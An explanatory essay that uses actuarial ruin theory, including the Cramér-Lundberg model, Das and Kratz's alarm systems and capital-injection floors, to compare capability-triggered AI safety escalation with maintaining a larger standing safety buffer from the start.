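# Capability-triggered safety escalation versus a larger up-front safety margin: a comparison using ruin theory

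## Standing buffers, triggered top-ups and ruin theory

Capability-triggered safety escalation is a policy for developers of advanced AI models. The developer runs a model under moderate safeguards and promises stronger ones, or a pause, once the model reaches a capability threshold, which is a stated level of dangerous ability. The alternative is a standing buffer, in which the developer puts the stronger safeguards in place at the start and keeps them there whether or not it detects that level of ability. A standing buffer costs more because the developer pays for protection that many models may never need. The triggered policy, however, protects people only if the developer detects the dangerous ability early enough and then keeps its promise.

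The promise is usually an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place. If Y is not ready, the developer delays deployment or development until it is.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, set it out a year later in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington. His main example is a model that could talk a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. A developer with such a model would have to make sure that even a determined user reliably fails to get that help, and that terrorists are very unlikely to steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run a copy. Models without the ability would carry none of this burden. Karnofsky also saw a political advantage. People who expect the ability to appear soon and people who doubt that it ever will can support the same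 commitment, since the doubters expect it to cost little more than some testing. (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks along these lines by then.)

Insurers face a similar choice. An insurer needs capital to get through a bad run of claims, but capital held in reserve earns less than it could elsewhere, and sometimes the insurer cannot raise enough at the outset. Das and Kratz (2010), in *Alarm System for Insurance Companies*, proposed starting with less capital and adding more when an alarm sounds. They compared this with starting with a correspondingly larger sum and no alarm. The added capital is called a top-up or, in the actuarial literature, a capital injection. The comparison uses ruin theory, a branch of mathematics that is useful for AI safety because it gives a probability of failure for each option, which makes it possible to ask how much starting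 capital a given alarm can replace.

### The Cramér-Lundberg model

The standard model of ruin theory takes its name from Filip Lundberg and Harald Cramér. Martin-Löf and Sköllermo (2011), in *Notes on risk theory*, date its first formulations to the beginning of the twentieth century and most of the theory of ruin probabilities to the 1930s through the 1950s. The model follows a single quantity, the insurer's surplus:

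U(t) = u + ct − S(t)

U(t) is the insurer's capital at time t, and u is its starting capital. Premiums arrive at a constant rate c, so they total ct by time t. S(t) is the total paid for losses by time t.

Losses arrive at random at an average rate of λ per unit of time, and a loss this week makes a loss next week neither more nor less likely (a Poisson process, in the language of probability). Their sizes are also random. Each is independent of the others, and all come from one distribution with mean m. The insurer therefore expects to pay out λm per unit of time. It charges somewhat more than that:

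c = (1 + θ)λm

θ is the premium loading. With θ = 0.2, the insurer collects 20% more than it expects to pay. The model is deliberately simple. Qazvini (2016), in *Risk models with capital injections*, a doctoral thesis on the kind of top-up discussed here, notes that it ignores investment income, tax and expenses.

The surplus rises at a constant rate between losses and drops suddenly when a loss occurs. Ruin is the first time the surplus falls below zero. It can therefore happen only when a loss occurs, and that loss usually leaves a deficit. For AI, the counterpart of ruin is a loss that the safeguards cannot absorb or reverse.

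The ruin probability ψ(u) is the chance that ruin ever happens when the starting capital is u. Actuaries also use a finite-time version, ψ(u, t), the chance that ruin happens by time t. It never decreases as t grows, and it approaches ψ(u). The finite-time version applies when a developer needs safeguards to hold for a set period, such as two years while better ones are built, and ψ(u) applies when there is no such end date.

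Ruin depends on the whole path of the balance, not just where it ends. Martin-Löf and Sköllermo consider an insurer that starts with no capital and whose losses by time t total x, less than the premiums ct. It is solvent at time t, but they prove that the probability it was solvent throughout is only 1 − x/ct. If losses have consumed half the premiums, there is an even chance that the insurer was insolvent at some point before t, so a positive final balance is weak evidence that the margin was adequate.

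An insurer has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the loading θ is positive. Otherwise, as *Rate of Convergence of the Probability of Ruin in the Cramér-Lundberg Model* (2019) states, "eventual ruin is certain". By the law of large numbers, the average change in surplus per unit of time converges to c − λm, which equals θλm. When θ is positive, the surplus drifts upward, and an insurer that survives the early period becomes steadily safer. When θ is negative, the surplus drifts downward, and more starting capital only delays ruin. When θ is zero, there is no drift, but the random swings grow without limit and one eventually exhausts the surplus.

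### An exact ruin probability, and Lundberg's bound

For most loss distributions no simple formula for ψ(u) exists. The great exception is the exponential distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is exp(−x/m). Let the mean loss be 1, let losses arrive at rate λ = 1, and let the premium be c = 1.2, so that θ = 0.2. Then

ψ(u) = 0.833 exp(−u/6)

Martin-Löf and Sköllermo give the full argument for the formula, which is short and needs little mathematics. It uses the record highs of the insurer's net loss, S(t) − ct. The chance that the net loss ever rises above its starting level is λm/c, here 1/1.2, or 0.833. After each record the process starts afresh, with the same 0.833 chance of another. Each record exceeds the previous one by a random step, and when losses are exponential with mean 1, so are the steps. Ruin happens if the steps add up to more than u. The chance of stopping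 after each step is one in six, so the number of steps, once there is at least one, averages six. The sum of that many exponential steps is also exponential, with mean 6. The 0.833 in front of the formula is therefore the chance of at least one step, and the 6 in the exponent is the mean of the sum.

With a starting capital of 15, the formula gives 0.833 × exp(−2.5), a ruin probability of 6.8%. With 20, it gives 3.0%. Every additional 4.2 units of capital, roughly four average losses, halves the probability. Under the same assumptions, Qazvini lists the capital needed as 16.88 for a ruin probability of 5% and 26.54 for 1%. Going from 5% to 1% therefore takes almost ten average losses' worth of extra capital, all of it in place before anything has gone wrong. A triggered top-up is meant to reduce the capital needed up front.

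Lundberg found a bound that covers many more distributions than the exponential:

ψ(u) ≤ exp(−Ru)

The adjustment coefficient R is the positive solution r of the equation λ + cr = λE[exp(rX)], where X is the size of a single loss and E denotes an average. A larger R means a safer insurer. For exponential losses, *Singular Problems for Integro-Differential Equations in Dynamic Insurance Models* (2015) gives R as (c − λm)/(mc). In the example this is 0.2/1.2, the same one-sixth as before, so the exact answer is 0.833 times the bound.

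| Starting capital u | Exact ruin probability | Lundberg's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.3% | 100% |
| 5 | 36.2% | 43.5% |
| 10 | 15.7% | 18.9% |
| 15 | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| 20 | 3.0% | 3.6% |

The bound applies only if R exists, and R exists only if the average of exp(rX) is finite for some positive r. This requires very large losses to be exponentially rare. If they are more common, the equation has no positive solution, so the bound does not apply and we can no longer assume that each fixed addition of capital divides the risk by a fixed factor.

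### Light and heavy tails

The condition on R also separates light-tailed losses from heavy-tailed ones. *Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model* (Klinge and Schmeck, 2026) defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if the average of exp(rX) is infinite for every positive r. Otherwise it is light-tailed. As losses get larger, their probability falls exponentially fast if the distribution is light-tailed, and more slowly than any exponential if it is heavy-tailed.

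The exponential distribution is the standard light-tailed example, and the Pareto distribution is the standard heavy-tailed one. Qazvini uses a Pareto distribution in which the chance of a loss above x is (3/(3 + x))⁴. Its mean is 1, the same as that of the exponential losses above. An observer with a short record of ordinary-sized losses would struggle to tell the two distributions apart, but their probabilities of large losses differ greatly. A loss of more than ten times the mean has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the exponential distribution and about 1 in 350 under the Pareto. At a hundred times the mean, the Pareto probability is still around 1 in 1.4 million, while the exponential probability has more than forty zeros after the decimal point.

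The exponent in the Pareto formula, 4 in this case, is the tail index. Far out in the tail, doubling the size of a loss divides its probability by 2 to the power of the index, which is 16 when the index is 4 and 4 when it is 2. So a lower index means a heavier tail. The variance is infinite when the index is 2 or below, and the mean is also infinite when it is 1 or below. Das and Kratz point out that if the expected loss is infinite, no finite premium can exceed it, so the insurer cannot meet the requirement of a positive θ.

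Losses that are small individually can produce a heavy tail if many occur together. Klinge and Schmeck start with light-tailed losses and bunch some of them together, as when a hailstorm damages thousands of cars in an afternoon. They keep the expected total and the fair premium unchanged, so average losses don't reveal the bunching. If the sizes of the bunches are heavy-tailed, they show that the ruin probability falls only as a power of capital instead of exponentially, and that this power can be arbitrarily small. Even if every recorded AI incident has been small, total losses could therefore be heavy-tailed if many incidents can happen at once.

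The tail also affects how ruin happens. With light-tailed losses, ruin typically follows a run of moderately bad luck. For heavy-tailed losses, *Ruin Probabilities for Risk Process in a Regime Switching Environment* (2021) uses the principle of a single big jump, by which the worst point on the path is essentially due to one very large loss. An alarm that relies on detecting gradual deterioration is therefore much better suited to light-tailed losses.

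### Three kinds of alarm

Here, an alarm is a rule, fixed in advance, for when protection must increase. Insurance and AI papers use the word for different rules, so a result about one rule does not necessarily apply to another.

Das and Kratz compute the alarm time before the business opens, using the distribution of the ruin time. The insurer chooses a window d and two small probabilities, α and β. The alarm time is the earliest moment s that meets two conditions: an insurer still solvent at s has at least a 1 − α chance of ruin within the next d units of time, and the chance of surviving to s is at least 1 − β. Das and Kratz suggest a moderate α, such as 0.4, because a 60% chance of ruin is already bad enough to act on. Later events don't change the alarm time, although they note that an insurer could revise it in practice as claims come in.

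Such an alarm date can be very sensitive to the settings. In their simulation with exponential losses, with α at 0.4 and β at 0.025, a window of 1 puts the alarm at time 0.11. With a window of 1.1, the alarm sounds immediately. With a window of 0.95, it does not sound, because the danger never looks imminent enough during the brief period in which survival is still 97.5% likely. An AI developer who promised stronger security by a certain date, based on a forecast of model progress, would be using this type of alarm, and the date would be similarly sensitive to the forecast.

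**A fall in the surplus.** In the model that Qazvini studies, the insurer chooses a floor k above zero. Whenever a loss takes the surplus from above k to somewhere between zero and k, a top-up immediately restores it to k. The value of this arrangement has an exact formula when losses are exponential. Nobody knows the alarm time in advance because it depends on the losses that occur. The insurer needs an accurate view of the current surplus, but no forecast. However, the top-up comes only after a loss, and a single loss that takes the surplus from above k to below zero causes ruin before any top-up can arrive. The AI equivalent would be a promise to tighten safeguards after an incident of a given severity.

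**A measured capability.** Under the if-then commitment, the developer tests what the model can do, and the test result triggers the escalation, rather than a date or a loss. Ideally this happens before anyone has been harmed, which is an advantage over waiting for the surplus to fall. However, the developer has to infer a danger from a test. For the weapons example, Karnofsky describes the ideal experiment as giving determined novices the model and basic equipment, and seeing whether they succeed more often than a control group without the model. No one can responsibly run that experiment, but researchers can substitute laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, which are slow and expensive, or written questions about biology and chemistry, which were the most common choice in 2024.

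The written questions are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably far from the threshold, while one that passes may or may not be near it. Karnofsky proposes triggering the safeguards when tests suggest that the capability is close, and he calls the resulting gap a "buffer". In ruin theory terms, it is closer to lead time, the interval between the warning and the danger, than to a standing buffer, because it gives no protection if the tests fail to give a warning.

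The most important difference for this comparison is probably that the Cramér-Lundberg model keeps the danger constant while the surplus moves, whereas a capability threshold marks a change in the danger itself. In the model, λ and the distribution of losses never change. Actuaries do have models in which the arrival rate and the size of losses depend on a changing environment, and Qazvini devotes a chapter to them. But suppose that, in the simple model, λ rises permanently from 1 to 1.3 while the premium stays at 1.2. The loading is now negative and ruin is certain. A starting capital of 20, which used to hold the ruin probability to 3%, lasts for 210 units of time on average. Such a buffer can provide time for an escalation, but it cannot replace one that brings losses back below income.

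## Giving both strategies the same budget

The cost of a triggered plan includes the capital it adds later as well as its starting capital. An insurer that starts with 50 and adds 5 on each of four later dates will have paid in 70 by the end. If it survives longer than an insurer that starts with 50 and adds nothing, that shows only that more capital is safer. To find out whether the timing helps, we have to give the second insurer the same total budget, held as a larger buffer from the start. There are three reasonable ways to do that, and the better strategy can depend on which one we use.

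### Three budget rules

The simplest rule is to make total spending equal, without discounting later spending. If the triggered plan is certain to spend 50 now and 20 later, the up-front plan starts with 70.

Equalising present value allows for the fact that money not yet needed can earn a return elsewhere. At a continuously compounded interest rate r, a payment of u₁ at time A₁ costs u₁exp(−rA₁) today. The rival therefore starts with

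u₀ + u₁exp(−rA₁) + u₂exp(−rA₂) + …

where u₀ is the triggered plan's starting capital and the other terms are its top-ups. Das and Kratz use this rule. Setting r to zero brings back equal totals.

Neither rule allows for an alarm that may never sound. Suppose an insurer holds 50 and will add 20 only if an alarm sounds, which happens one time in four. It pays 55 on average, so under a rule of equal expected cost, the insurer with the larger up-front reserve would start with 55. In *On Devising Various Alarm Systems for Insurance Companies*, a longer working paper behind their article, Das and Kratz say that a fair comparison for alarms with unpredictable dates would use the expected discounted amount, which combines this rule with present value. Expected cost is a natural measure for a bank that backs many insurers, because the payments average out. A single insurer still has to find the whole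 20 if its alarm sounds.

### With equal totals, paying at the start never does worse

Let C be the total that both insurers pay, and let K(t) be the amount that the triggered insurer has paid in by time t. K(t) starts below C, rises with each top-up and never exceeds C. If both insurers collect the same premiums and suffer the same losses, their surpluses are:

- standing buffer: C + ct − S(t)
- triggered top-ups: K(t) + ct − S(t)

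The standing insurer's surplus exceeds the triggered insurer's by C − K(t), which is never negative. So if a loss ruins the standing insurer, the triggered insurer is ruined at the same moment or earlier. This is true for every possible sequence of losses, so the standing buffer's probability of ruin over any period is no higher than the triggered buffer's.

For example, suppose one insurer starts with 70, and another starts with 50 and adds 20 at time 1. At time 0.5, total losses exceed total premiums by 60, and after that the premiums catch up. The first insurer survives, but the second is insolvent before its top-up arrives. The opposite result is impossible, because the first insurer is ruined only if losses exceed premiums by more than 70, and the second never has more than 70 to cover the difference.

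This argument holds for losses of any size and frequency, whether or not they are independent, and for any alarm. Even an alarm with perfect foresight could only match the standing buffer. The one important assumption is that holding capital early does not change the premiums or the losses.

A trigger can therefore gain only from a return on waiting or from not spending when no alarm sounds. For an AI developer, a return on waiting might mean that safeguards become cheaper or better with time.

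The return must also be one that the standing buffer can't earn. The Cramér-Lundberg model includes no interest on the surplus, so in Das and Kratz's comparison, money earns r outside the insurer and nothing inside it. If the surplus also earned r, the part of the larger starting capital that corresponds to the first top-up, u₁exp(−rA₁), would grow to exactly u₁ by the date of that top-up, and likewise for the others. The standing insurer would have a larger surplus until the last top-up and the same surplus afterwards, so once again it could not do worse. Any advantage of topping up later therefore depends on the gap between what money earns elsewhere and what it earns as a buffer. Insurers invest their reserves, so in practice that gap is smaller than the interest rate.

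The gain from not spending, by contrast, depends heavily on the quality of the alarm. In the example where the alarm has a one-in-four chance of sounding, the triggered insurer ends up with 70 against its rival's 55 if it sounds, and 50 against 55 if it doesn't. The triggered insurer does better overall if the alarm tends to sound in the cases where an extra 15 prevents ruin, and sounds early enough. Top-ups triggered by a fall in the surplus can produce this gain, but top-ups on fixed dates cannot.

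### How Das and Kratz set the alarm

Das and Kratz's alarm sounds at the first time s that meets two conditions: an insurer still solvent at s has at least a 1 − α chance of ruin within the window d, and the chance of surviving to s is at least 1 − β. The window must be long enough for new capital to help but short enough that the danger is imminent. With α = 0.45, the chance of ruin must be at least 55%. A larger α lowers that threshold, so the alarm sounds earlier.

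In the simulations, changing β can add or remove an alarm but never changes its date. This is because the chance of having survived can only fall over time, so once it drops below 1 − β, no later moment can meet the second condition.

After each top-up, Das and Kratz repeat the calculation with the larger capital, starting from the last alarm and assuming the insurer has survived until then. This gives a fixed list of dates, which the insurer can work out only if it knows exactly how often losses arrive and how large they tend to be.

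The two conditions also limit which insurers can use such an alarm. Together they imply that, without a top-up, the chance of ruin in the window after the alarm is at least (1 − α)(1 − β). With α = 0.45 and β = 0.225, that is 43%. If an insurer's chance of ever being ruined is below 43%, the alarm never sounds, whatever the window. With exponential losses of mean 1 and a premium loading of 20%, a starting capital of just over 4, or about four average losses, is enough to rule the alarm out. An insurer with so little capital is already in serious trouble. In all three examples that Das and Kratz simulate, expected losses exceed premiums, so ruin is certain.

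### The Pareto example

The main comparison uses Pareto losses with a tail index of 0.95, so the mean loss is infinite. In each unit of time, an average of 20 losses arrive and the business collects a premium of 40. It can look healthy for a while because the median loss is about 1.07, and 20 losses of that size would cost about 21, roughly half the premium. But about one loss in 42 is larger than 50, so a loss that large arrives roughly every two units of time.

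The insurer starts with 50 and adds 5 at each alarm. With α = 0.45, β = 0.225 and d = 1, there are four alarms, at t = 0.29, 0.58, 0.91 and 1.28. Das and Kratz ran 100,000 simulations and compared this plan with several larger starting amounts, each equal to the plan's present value at the interest rate shown. The table gives the probability of surviving to each time, and its last column is for an insurer that starts with 50 and adds nothing.

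| Time | 50 plus four top-ups | 70 (0%) | 68.54 (10%) | 66.00 (30%) | 59.94 (100%) | 50 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.847 | 0.887 | 0.885 | 0.881 | 0.870 | 0.847 |
| 0.58 | 0.703 | 0.760 | 0.756 | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.686 |
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.584 | 0.578 | 0.568 | 0.540 | 0.486 |
| 2 | 0.265 | 0.276 | 0.270 | 0.260 | 0.235 | 0.194 |
| 3 | 0.116 | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.110 | 0.096 | 0.074 |
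| 5 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

With the same total budget, the alarm plan necessarily does worse. Its largest shortfall in the published figures is 5.7 percentage points, at the second alarm. The shortfall is 4.8 points at t = 1 and 0.3 points at t = 3.

Das and Kratz describe the alarm plan as beneficial at t = 3 if interest is 10% or higher, but at exactly 10% the figures for the two plans are the same to three decimal places. At higher rates the alarm plan is ahead sooner, by t = 1.75 at 30% and by t = 1.25 at 100%. The unit of time is arbitrary, so these rates need not be extreme. If one unit is ten years, 100% is about 10% a year.

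We can apply the expected-cost rule to this example, though Das and Kratz do not. Their insurer makes each top-up only if it is still solvent on that date. Its chances of being solvent on the four dates are 0.847, 0.703, 0.566 and 0.442, so the expected total of the top-ups is about 12.8 instead of 20. The rival plan should then start with 62.8, even if interest is zero. Interpolating between the published figures, we estimate that its chance of survival is about 0.55 to t = 1 and 0.10 to t = 3. The alarm plan's chances are 0.536 and 0.116, so it is behind at t = 1 and ahead at t = 3.

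So the choice of budget rule can reverse the result. But here the whole saving comes from insurers that failed before they could pay. Their investors keep that money and can reasonably count it, but an AI developer should get no credit for the cost of safeguards it never built because a disaster came first. For a safety comparison, the budget should include the full cost of the escalation on those paths.

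The alarm's requirements are also hard to satisfy in this example. Das and Kratz want β to be small, so that ruin before the alarm is unlikely, but with these values of α and d, their tables show an alarm when β is 0.15 and none when it is 0.125. The date of the first alarm varies even for identical settings, from 0.24 in one table to 0.26 in another and 0.29 in the main example, presumably because of random variation between simulations.

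### Does the alarm win in the long run?

When the totals are equal, the path-by-path argument shows that the alarm plan can never be ahead of the insurer that starts with 70. Das and Kratz write that "In the longer run, the alarm system is expected to win", and that their study confirms it, but this is false for equal totals. In the working paper, they state that paying the total at the beginning gives a lower ruin probability. In the article, they limit this to "at least in the short time horizon", which isn't necessary when the totals are equal.

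The gap shrinks over time because insurers with the larger start eventually fail too. At the second alarm, about 5,700 of the 100,000 simulated insurers survive with 70 at the start but fail under the alarm plan. By t = 3, only about 300 of them still survive with the larger start. By t = 7, more than 99% of insurers have failed under either plan. If ruin is certain under both plans, both survival probabilities approach zero, and so does the difference between them. Das and Kratz acknowledge that comparing survival over an infinite horizon is "worthless" in such cases.

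For an insurer with a positive premium loading, ruin isn't certain and the gap would be permanent. On some paths the smaller starting capital runs out before the last top-up, and later payments can't reverse the ruin, although the larger starting capital would have lasted forever.

Interest gives the alarm plan a small advantage in this example. At 10% interest, an insurer on the alarm plan has paid in 70 after the fourth alarm, while one with the larger up-front margin has paid in a total of 68.54. An insurer that has survived that long under the alarm plan is slightly better protected from then on. The resulting lead is about 0.1 percentage points at t = 4, when fewer than one insurer in twenty is still solvent. In the summary of the published article, Das and Kratz limit the advantage to "certain interest regimes", which is much easier to defend than the claim about the long run.

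The result is hard to apply to a real warning system, partly because so many insurers fail before the first alarm. About 15% of the simulated insurers have failed by t = 0.29, compared with 11% of those that started with 70.

The other is that the dates are fixed. An insurer with a surplus of 60 at t = 0.29 receives the same 5 as an insurer with a surplus of 2. The simulation therefore tests payment by instalments, with dates chosen from a known loss distribution. It provides little evidence about an alarm that responds to new information, which might do considerably better. Das and Kratz outline two such alarms, one based on unusually large losses and the other on a low surplus, but they simulate survival only for the fixed dates.

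Fixed dates also make it dangerous to assume that the risk has fallen once the alarms stop. No alarm sounds after t = 1.28, but 56% of the insurers still solvent at t = 2 fail by t = 3, which is above the 55% needed for an alarm. The deadline that β creates prevents one from sounding. Only 60% of the insurers solvent at the fourth alarm survive to t = 2, and the second condition requires 77.5%. A developer who scheduled safety reviews this way could reach the end of the schedule with the danger as high as ever.

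### What the analytical bounds show

Simulations cover only particular cases, so Das and Kratz also derive general bounds on the difference

Δ(t) = P(ruin by t with alarms) − P(ruin by t with the larger start)

A positive Δ(t) means that the alarm plan is worse. Before the first alarm, Δ(t) cannot exceed β, because β limits the chance of ruin up to that point. The bound for later times uses a series of intermediate plans, starting with no alarms and adding one at a time. It is the sum of the bounds on the difference between each plan and the next. The method works for many loss distributions and doesn't require a positive premium loading.

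Its weakness is that each step assumes the most unfavourable surplus the insurer could have at the alarm. These worst cases would rarely occur together, so the total can be far above the true difference. In the Pareto example with 10% interest, the upper bounds are between 0.30 and 0.48. A bound of 0.48 allows the alarm plan to be 48 percentage points worse, though Das and Kratz find the figures encouraging because they are well below 1, and take them as a sign that alarms are competitive in general. Their lower bound for t = 0.4 is −0.40, which allows the alarm plan to be 40 points better. We can't tell from these bounds which plan is safer or whether the difference is large.

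The path-by-path argument gives much tighter bounds. Under the alarm plan, the insurer has paid in between 50 and 70 at all times. Its chance of survival must therefore lie between that of an insurer that starts with 50 and that of one that starts with 70, if neither adds capital later. At t = 1, those chances are 0.486 and 0.584. Compared with starting with 68.54, the alarm plan can lower the chance of survival by at most 9.2 percentage points and raise it by at most 0.6.

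| Time | Upper bound from Das and Kratz | Upper bound from holding at least 50 | Simulated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.052 | 0.043 |
| 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.083 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.092 | 0.042 |
| 1.37 | 0.46 | about 0.09 | about 0.03 |

The last row uses interpolated survival figures. At that time, the insurer with 68.54 has only about a 0.45 chance of having survived, so the alarm plan can't be 46 points worse, and the published bound of 0.46 rules out nothing.

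The tighter bounds apply to any trigger that moves an insurer between two levels of paid-in capital, and they require only the ruin probabilities at those levels. Even an excellent trigger can't make much difference if those probabilities are close. If they are far apart, the result depends on how often the extra capital arrives in time.

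## Calculating what a top-up is worth when losses are light-tailed

A top-up triggered by a fall in the surplus goes only to an insurer that is short of capital, unlike a top-up on a fixed date. In *Minimizing the ruin probability through capital injections*, Nie, Dickson and Li (2011) worked out how much such a top-up reduces the ruin probability, and whether an insurer with a fixed budget should give up some of its starting capital to pay for it.

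### The floor

In their model, an insurer starts with capital u, which is at least a floor k. A guarantor restores the surplus to k whenever a loss leaves it between 0 and k, but pays nothing if the loss takes it below zero.

Suppose the floor is 3 and the surplus is 4. A loss of 2 leaves a surplus of 2, so the guarantor pays 1. A loss of 5 leaves a deficit of 1, which is ruin. The guarantor could be a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) or the insurer's own shareholders.

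The guarantor rescues an insurer with a surplus of 0.1 but not one with a deficit of 0.1, which may seem odd. Zhang, Cheung and Yang (2017) point out in *On the compound Poisson risk model with periodic capital injections* that we can measure the surplus from k instead of from zero without changing anything else. The guarantor then covers shortfalls of up to k but not larger ones.

An insurer has little reason to top up its surplus early if someone can still rescue it after the surplus falls below zero. *Optimal dividend and capital injection under self-exciting claims* (2025) studies owners who have that option, in a model where each loss makes further losses more likely for a while. Their best strategy is to wait until the surplus is negative, then pay only if the business is worth more than the rescue costs. Maintaining a floor above zero is therefore worthwhile only when ruin is final,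 as it is for an AI loss that no one can reverse.

### Deriving the ruin probability

To calculate the value of the floor, we need to know how far the surplus falls as well as how often. Gerber, Goovaerts and Kaas introduced a function for this in *On the Probability and Severity of Ruin*. G(u, y) is the chance that an insurer with starting capital u and no guarantor is eventually ruined with a shortfall of at most y. As y grows, G(u, y) approaches the ordinary ruin probability ψ(u).

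Consider an insurer whose surplus is exactly k. For this insurer, dropping below k is the same event as ruin for an insurer with no capital, except that we measure the shortfall from k instead of from zero. With probability 1 − ψ(0), the surplus never drops below k. With probability G(0, k), it drops by k or less, the guarantor restores it, and the insurer faces the same odds again. With probability ψ(0) − G(0, k), the drop is larger than k and the insurer fails. If ψₖ denotes the ruin probability with the floor in place, then

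ψₖ(k) = [ψ(0) − G(0, k)] + G(0, k)ψₖ(k)

which rearranges to

ψₖ(k) = [ψ(0) − G(0, k)] / [1 − G(0, k)]

An insurer that starts above the floor has to fall through it before anything else can happen. Its chance of ever doing so is ψ(u − k), because it has u − k to lose first. Some of those falls are small enough for the guarantor to catch, and the insurer may then survive. Subtracting those cases gives

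ψₖ(u) = ψ(u − k) − G(u − k, k)[1 − ψₖ(k)]

Both formulas hold for any loss distribution, as long as the premium loading is positive. Dickson and Qazvini, in *Gerber-Shiu Analysis of a Risk Model with Capital Injections*, rederive them with more general tools and remark that the original argument was simpler. To use the formulas, we need G. For an insurer with no capital, Gerber and his co-authors give the density of a first drop of size x as λ/c times the chance that a single loss exceeds x, so G(0, k) depends directly on the tail of the loss distribution.

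Exponential losses have a property that makes the rest easy. When such a loss carries the surplus through a given level, the amount by which it overshoots is again exponential with the same mean, however high the surplus was before the loss. With a mean loss of 1,

G(u, y) = ψ(u)[1 − exp(−y)]

Substituting this into the two formulas and dividing by ψ(u), we get

ψₖ(u)/ψ(u) = exp(−λk/c) / [1 − ψ(0)(1 − exp(−k))]

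In the running example, λ = 1 and c = 1.2, so ψ(0) is 0.833. With a floor of 3, the numerator is 0.082, the denominator is 0.208 and the ratio is 0.394, so the floor reduces the probability of ruin by about 61%. That probability falls from 6.8% to 2.7% for an insurer that starts with 15, and from 50.5% to 19.9% for one that starts at the floor.

The formula no longer contains the starting capital u. More starting capital makes the surplus less likely ever to reach the floor, but if it does, the overshoot has the same distribution. This property is special to exponential losses.

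### The floor as an amount of standing capital

Each extra unit of starting capital multiplies the ruin probability by exp(−1/6), so reducing ruin by the same factor as the floor does would take −6 ln(0.394), or about 5.6, extra units. An insurer with 15 units and a floor of 3 is as safe as one with 20.6 units and no floor. The table repeats the calculation for other floors.

| Floor k | Share of drops below the floor that are fatal | Ruin probability relative to no floor | Equivalent extra starting capital |
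|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8% | 0.918 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 13.5% | 0.676 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 5.0% | 0.394 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.090 | 14.4 |
| 7 | 0.1% | 0.017 | 24.3 |

A low floor is worth almost nothing. At k = 1, more than a third of the drops below the floor ruin the insurer immediately, and the insurers that the guarantor rescues restart with capital equal to only one average loss. At higher floors, raising the floor by one unit is worth nearly five units of starting capital. It divides the chance that a given drop is fatal by about 2.7, while adding one unit of starting capital divides the ruin probability by only about 1.2. A higher floor is also closer to the starting capital, so the insurer reaches it more often, but this offsets only a small part of the gain.

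The guarantor's payments have a cost, of course. For exponential losses with mean 1, Nie and colleagues' results, which Zhang and colleagues restate, give the expected total of all payments before ruin as

ψ(u − k)[1 − (1 + k)exp(−k)] / [1 − ψ(0)(1 − exp(−k))]

With a starting capital of 15 and a floor of 3, the expected total payment is 0.43. The guarantor pays nothing in 89% of cases. In the other 11%, it makes almost five payments on average, totalling about 4.

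These payments have no upper limit, so no standing buffer could always match their total. If the two plans have equal expected cost, the rival insurer starts with 15.43 and has a ruin probability of 6.4%, compared with 2.7% for the insurer with the floor. The triggered plan does clearly better here, unlike in Das and Kratz's example, because its money goes only to insurers that get into trouble, which receive roughly ten times the average.

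### Buying the floor from the same budget

Nie and colleagues set a stricter test, in which the insurer has to buy the guarantee at the outset. It spends part of a fixed sum on the contract and keeps the rest as starting capital. They compare this insurer with one that keeps the whole sum.

With 15 units and no contract, the ruin probability is 6.84%. If the guarantor charges 1.6 times the expected cost of its payments, the best choice is to keep 10.05 units and spend the other 4.95 on a floor of 7.23. This lowers the ruin probability to 0.23%, about one-thirtieth as high. An insurer without a floor would need roughly 35 units to be equally safe.

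Top-ups are common under this contract. The insurer starts less than three average losses above its floor, so the chance that it ever needs a top-up is about 52%, and if it does, it needs six on average. In effect, the guarantor absorbs most of the ordinary bad luck, and the insurer keeps the risk of a single loss large enough to take it straight past the floor.

The best floor is also close to the highest one the insurer can afford. Paying for the contract reduces the insurer's starting capital and brings it closer to the floor, which raises the expected payments and therefore the price. When the price is 1.6 times the expected cost, this feedback means that an insurer with a budget of 15 cannot afford a floor above about 7.3.

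Zhang and colleagues show that buying a guarantee with too high a floor can make ruin more likely. In their version, the guarantor discounts future payments at 10%, charges 1.5 times the expected cost and tops up the surplus only at random inspections, which happen twice per unit of time on average. With a budget of 10, a floor of 7 costs 1.39 and reduces the probability of ruin from 15.7% to 1.9%. A floor of 8 costs 9.94, nearly the entire budget, and raises the probability to 25.4%.

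The contract also helps an insurer much less when it has little money. In the same model, with a budget of 2, the best contract lowers the probability of ruin only from 59.7% to 58.6%, because the insurer can't afford a floor high enough to keep many losses from causing ruin. So a trigger is a poor substitute for a standing buffer when the buffer is already small.

### What the gain depends on

Such a large improvement depends on four assumptions, and anyone applying the result elsewhere should check each of them.

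The benefit depends on losses being small relative to the floor. In the 15-unit contract, only about one drop in 1,400 exceeds the floor of 7.23. If one in 100 did, with starting capital and everything else unchanged, the ruin probability would be 3.0% instead of 0.23%. An insurer takes this risk each time it returns to the floor, so a modest error in the estimated tail can remove most of the benefit. With heavy-tailed losses, a floor of the same height stops far fewer of the dangerous drops.

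Payment must also be instant. In Nie and colleagues' model, the insurer returns to the floor before another loss can occur, so someone must watch the surplus continuously and have the money ready. Zhang and colleagues use periodic inspections because boards and reinsurers in practice look at the accounts at intervals, and an insurer can fail between inspections. An AI developer whose stronger safeguards take months to install fits Nie and colleagues' model even less well.

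This model also assumes that the guarantor always pays. Reinsurers can fail, and they are most likely to do so when their customers need them. *Optimal Reinsurance under Endogenous Default and Background Risk* (2025) models a reinsurer that defaults whenever the payment it owes exceeds its own reserves, so the largest claims are the least likely to be paid in full. *Value adjustments and dynamic hedging of reinsurance counterparty risk* (Ceci, 2019) describes a major reinsurer's default as rare but very costly for the insurer, and in its model losses also start to arrive faster when the reinsurer defaults.

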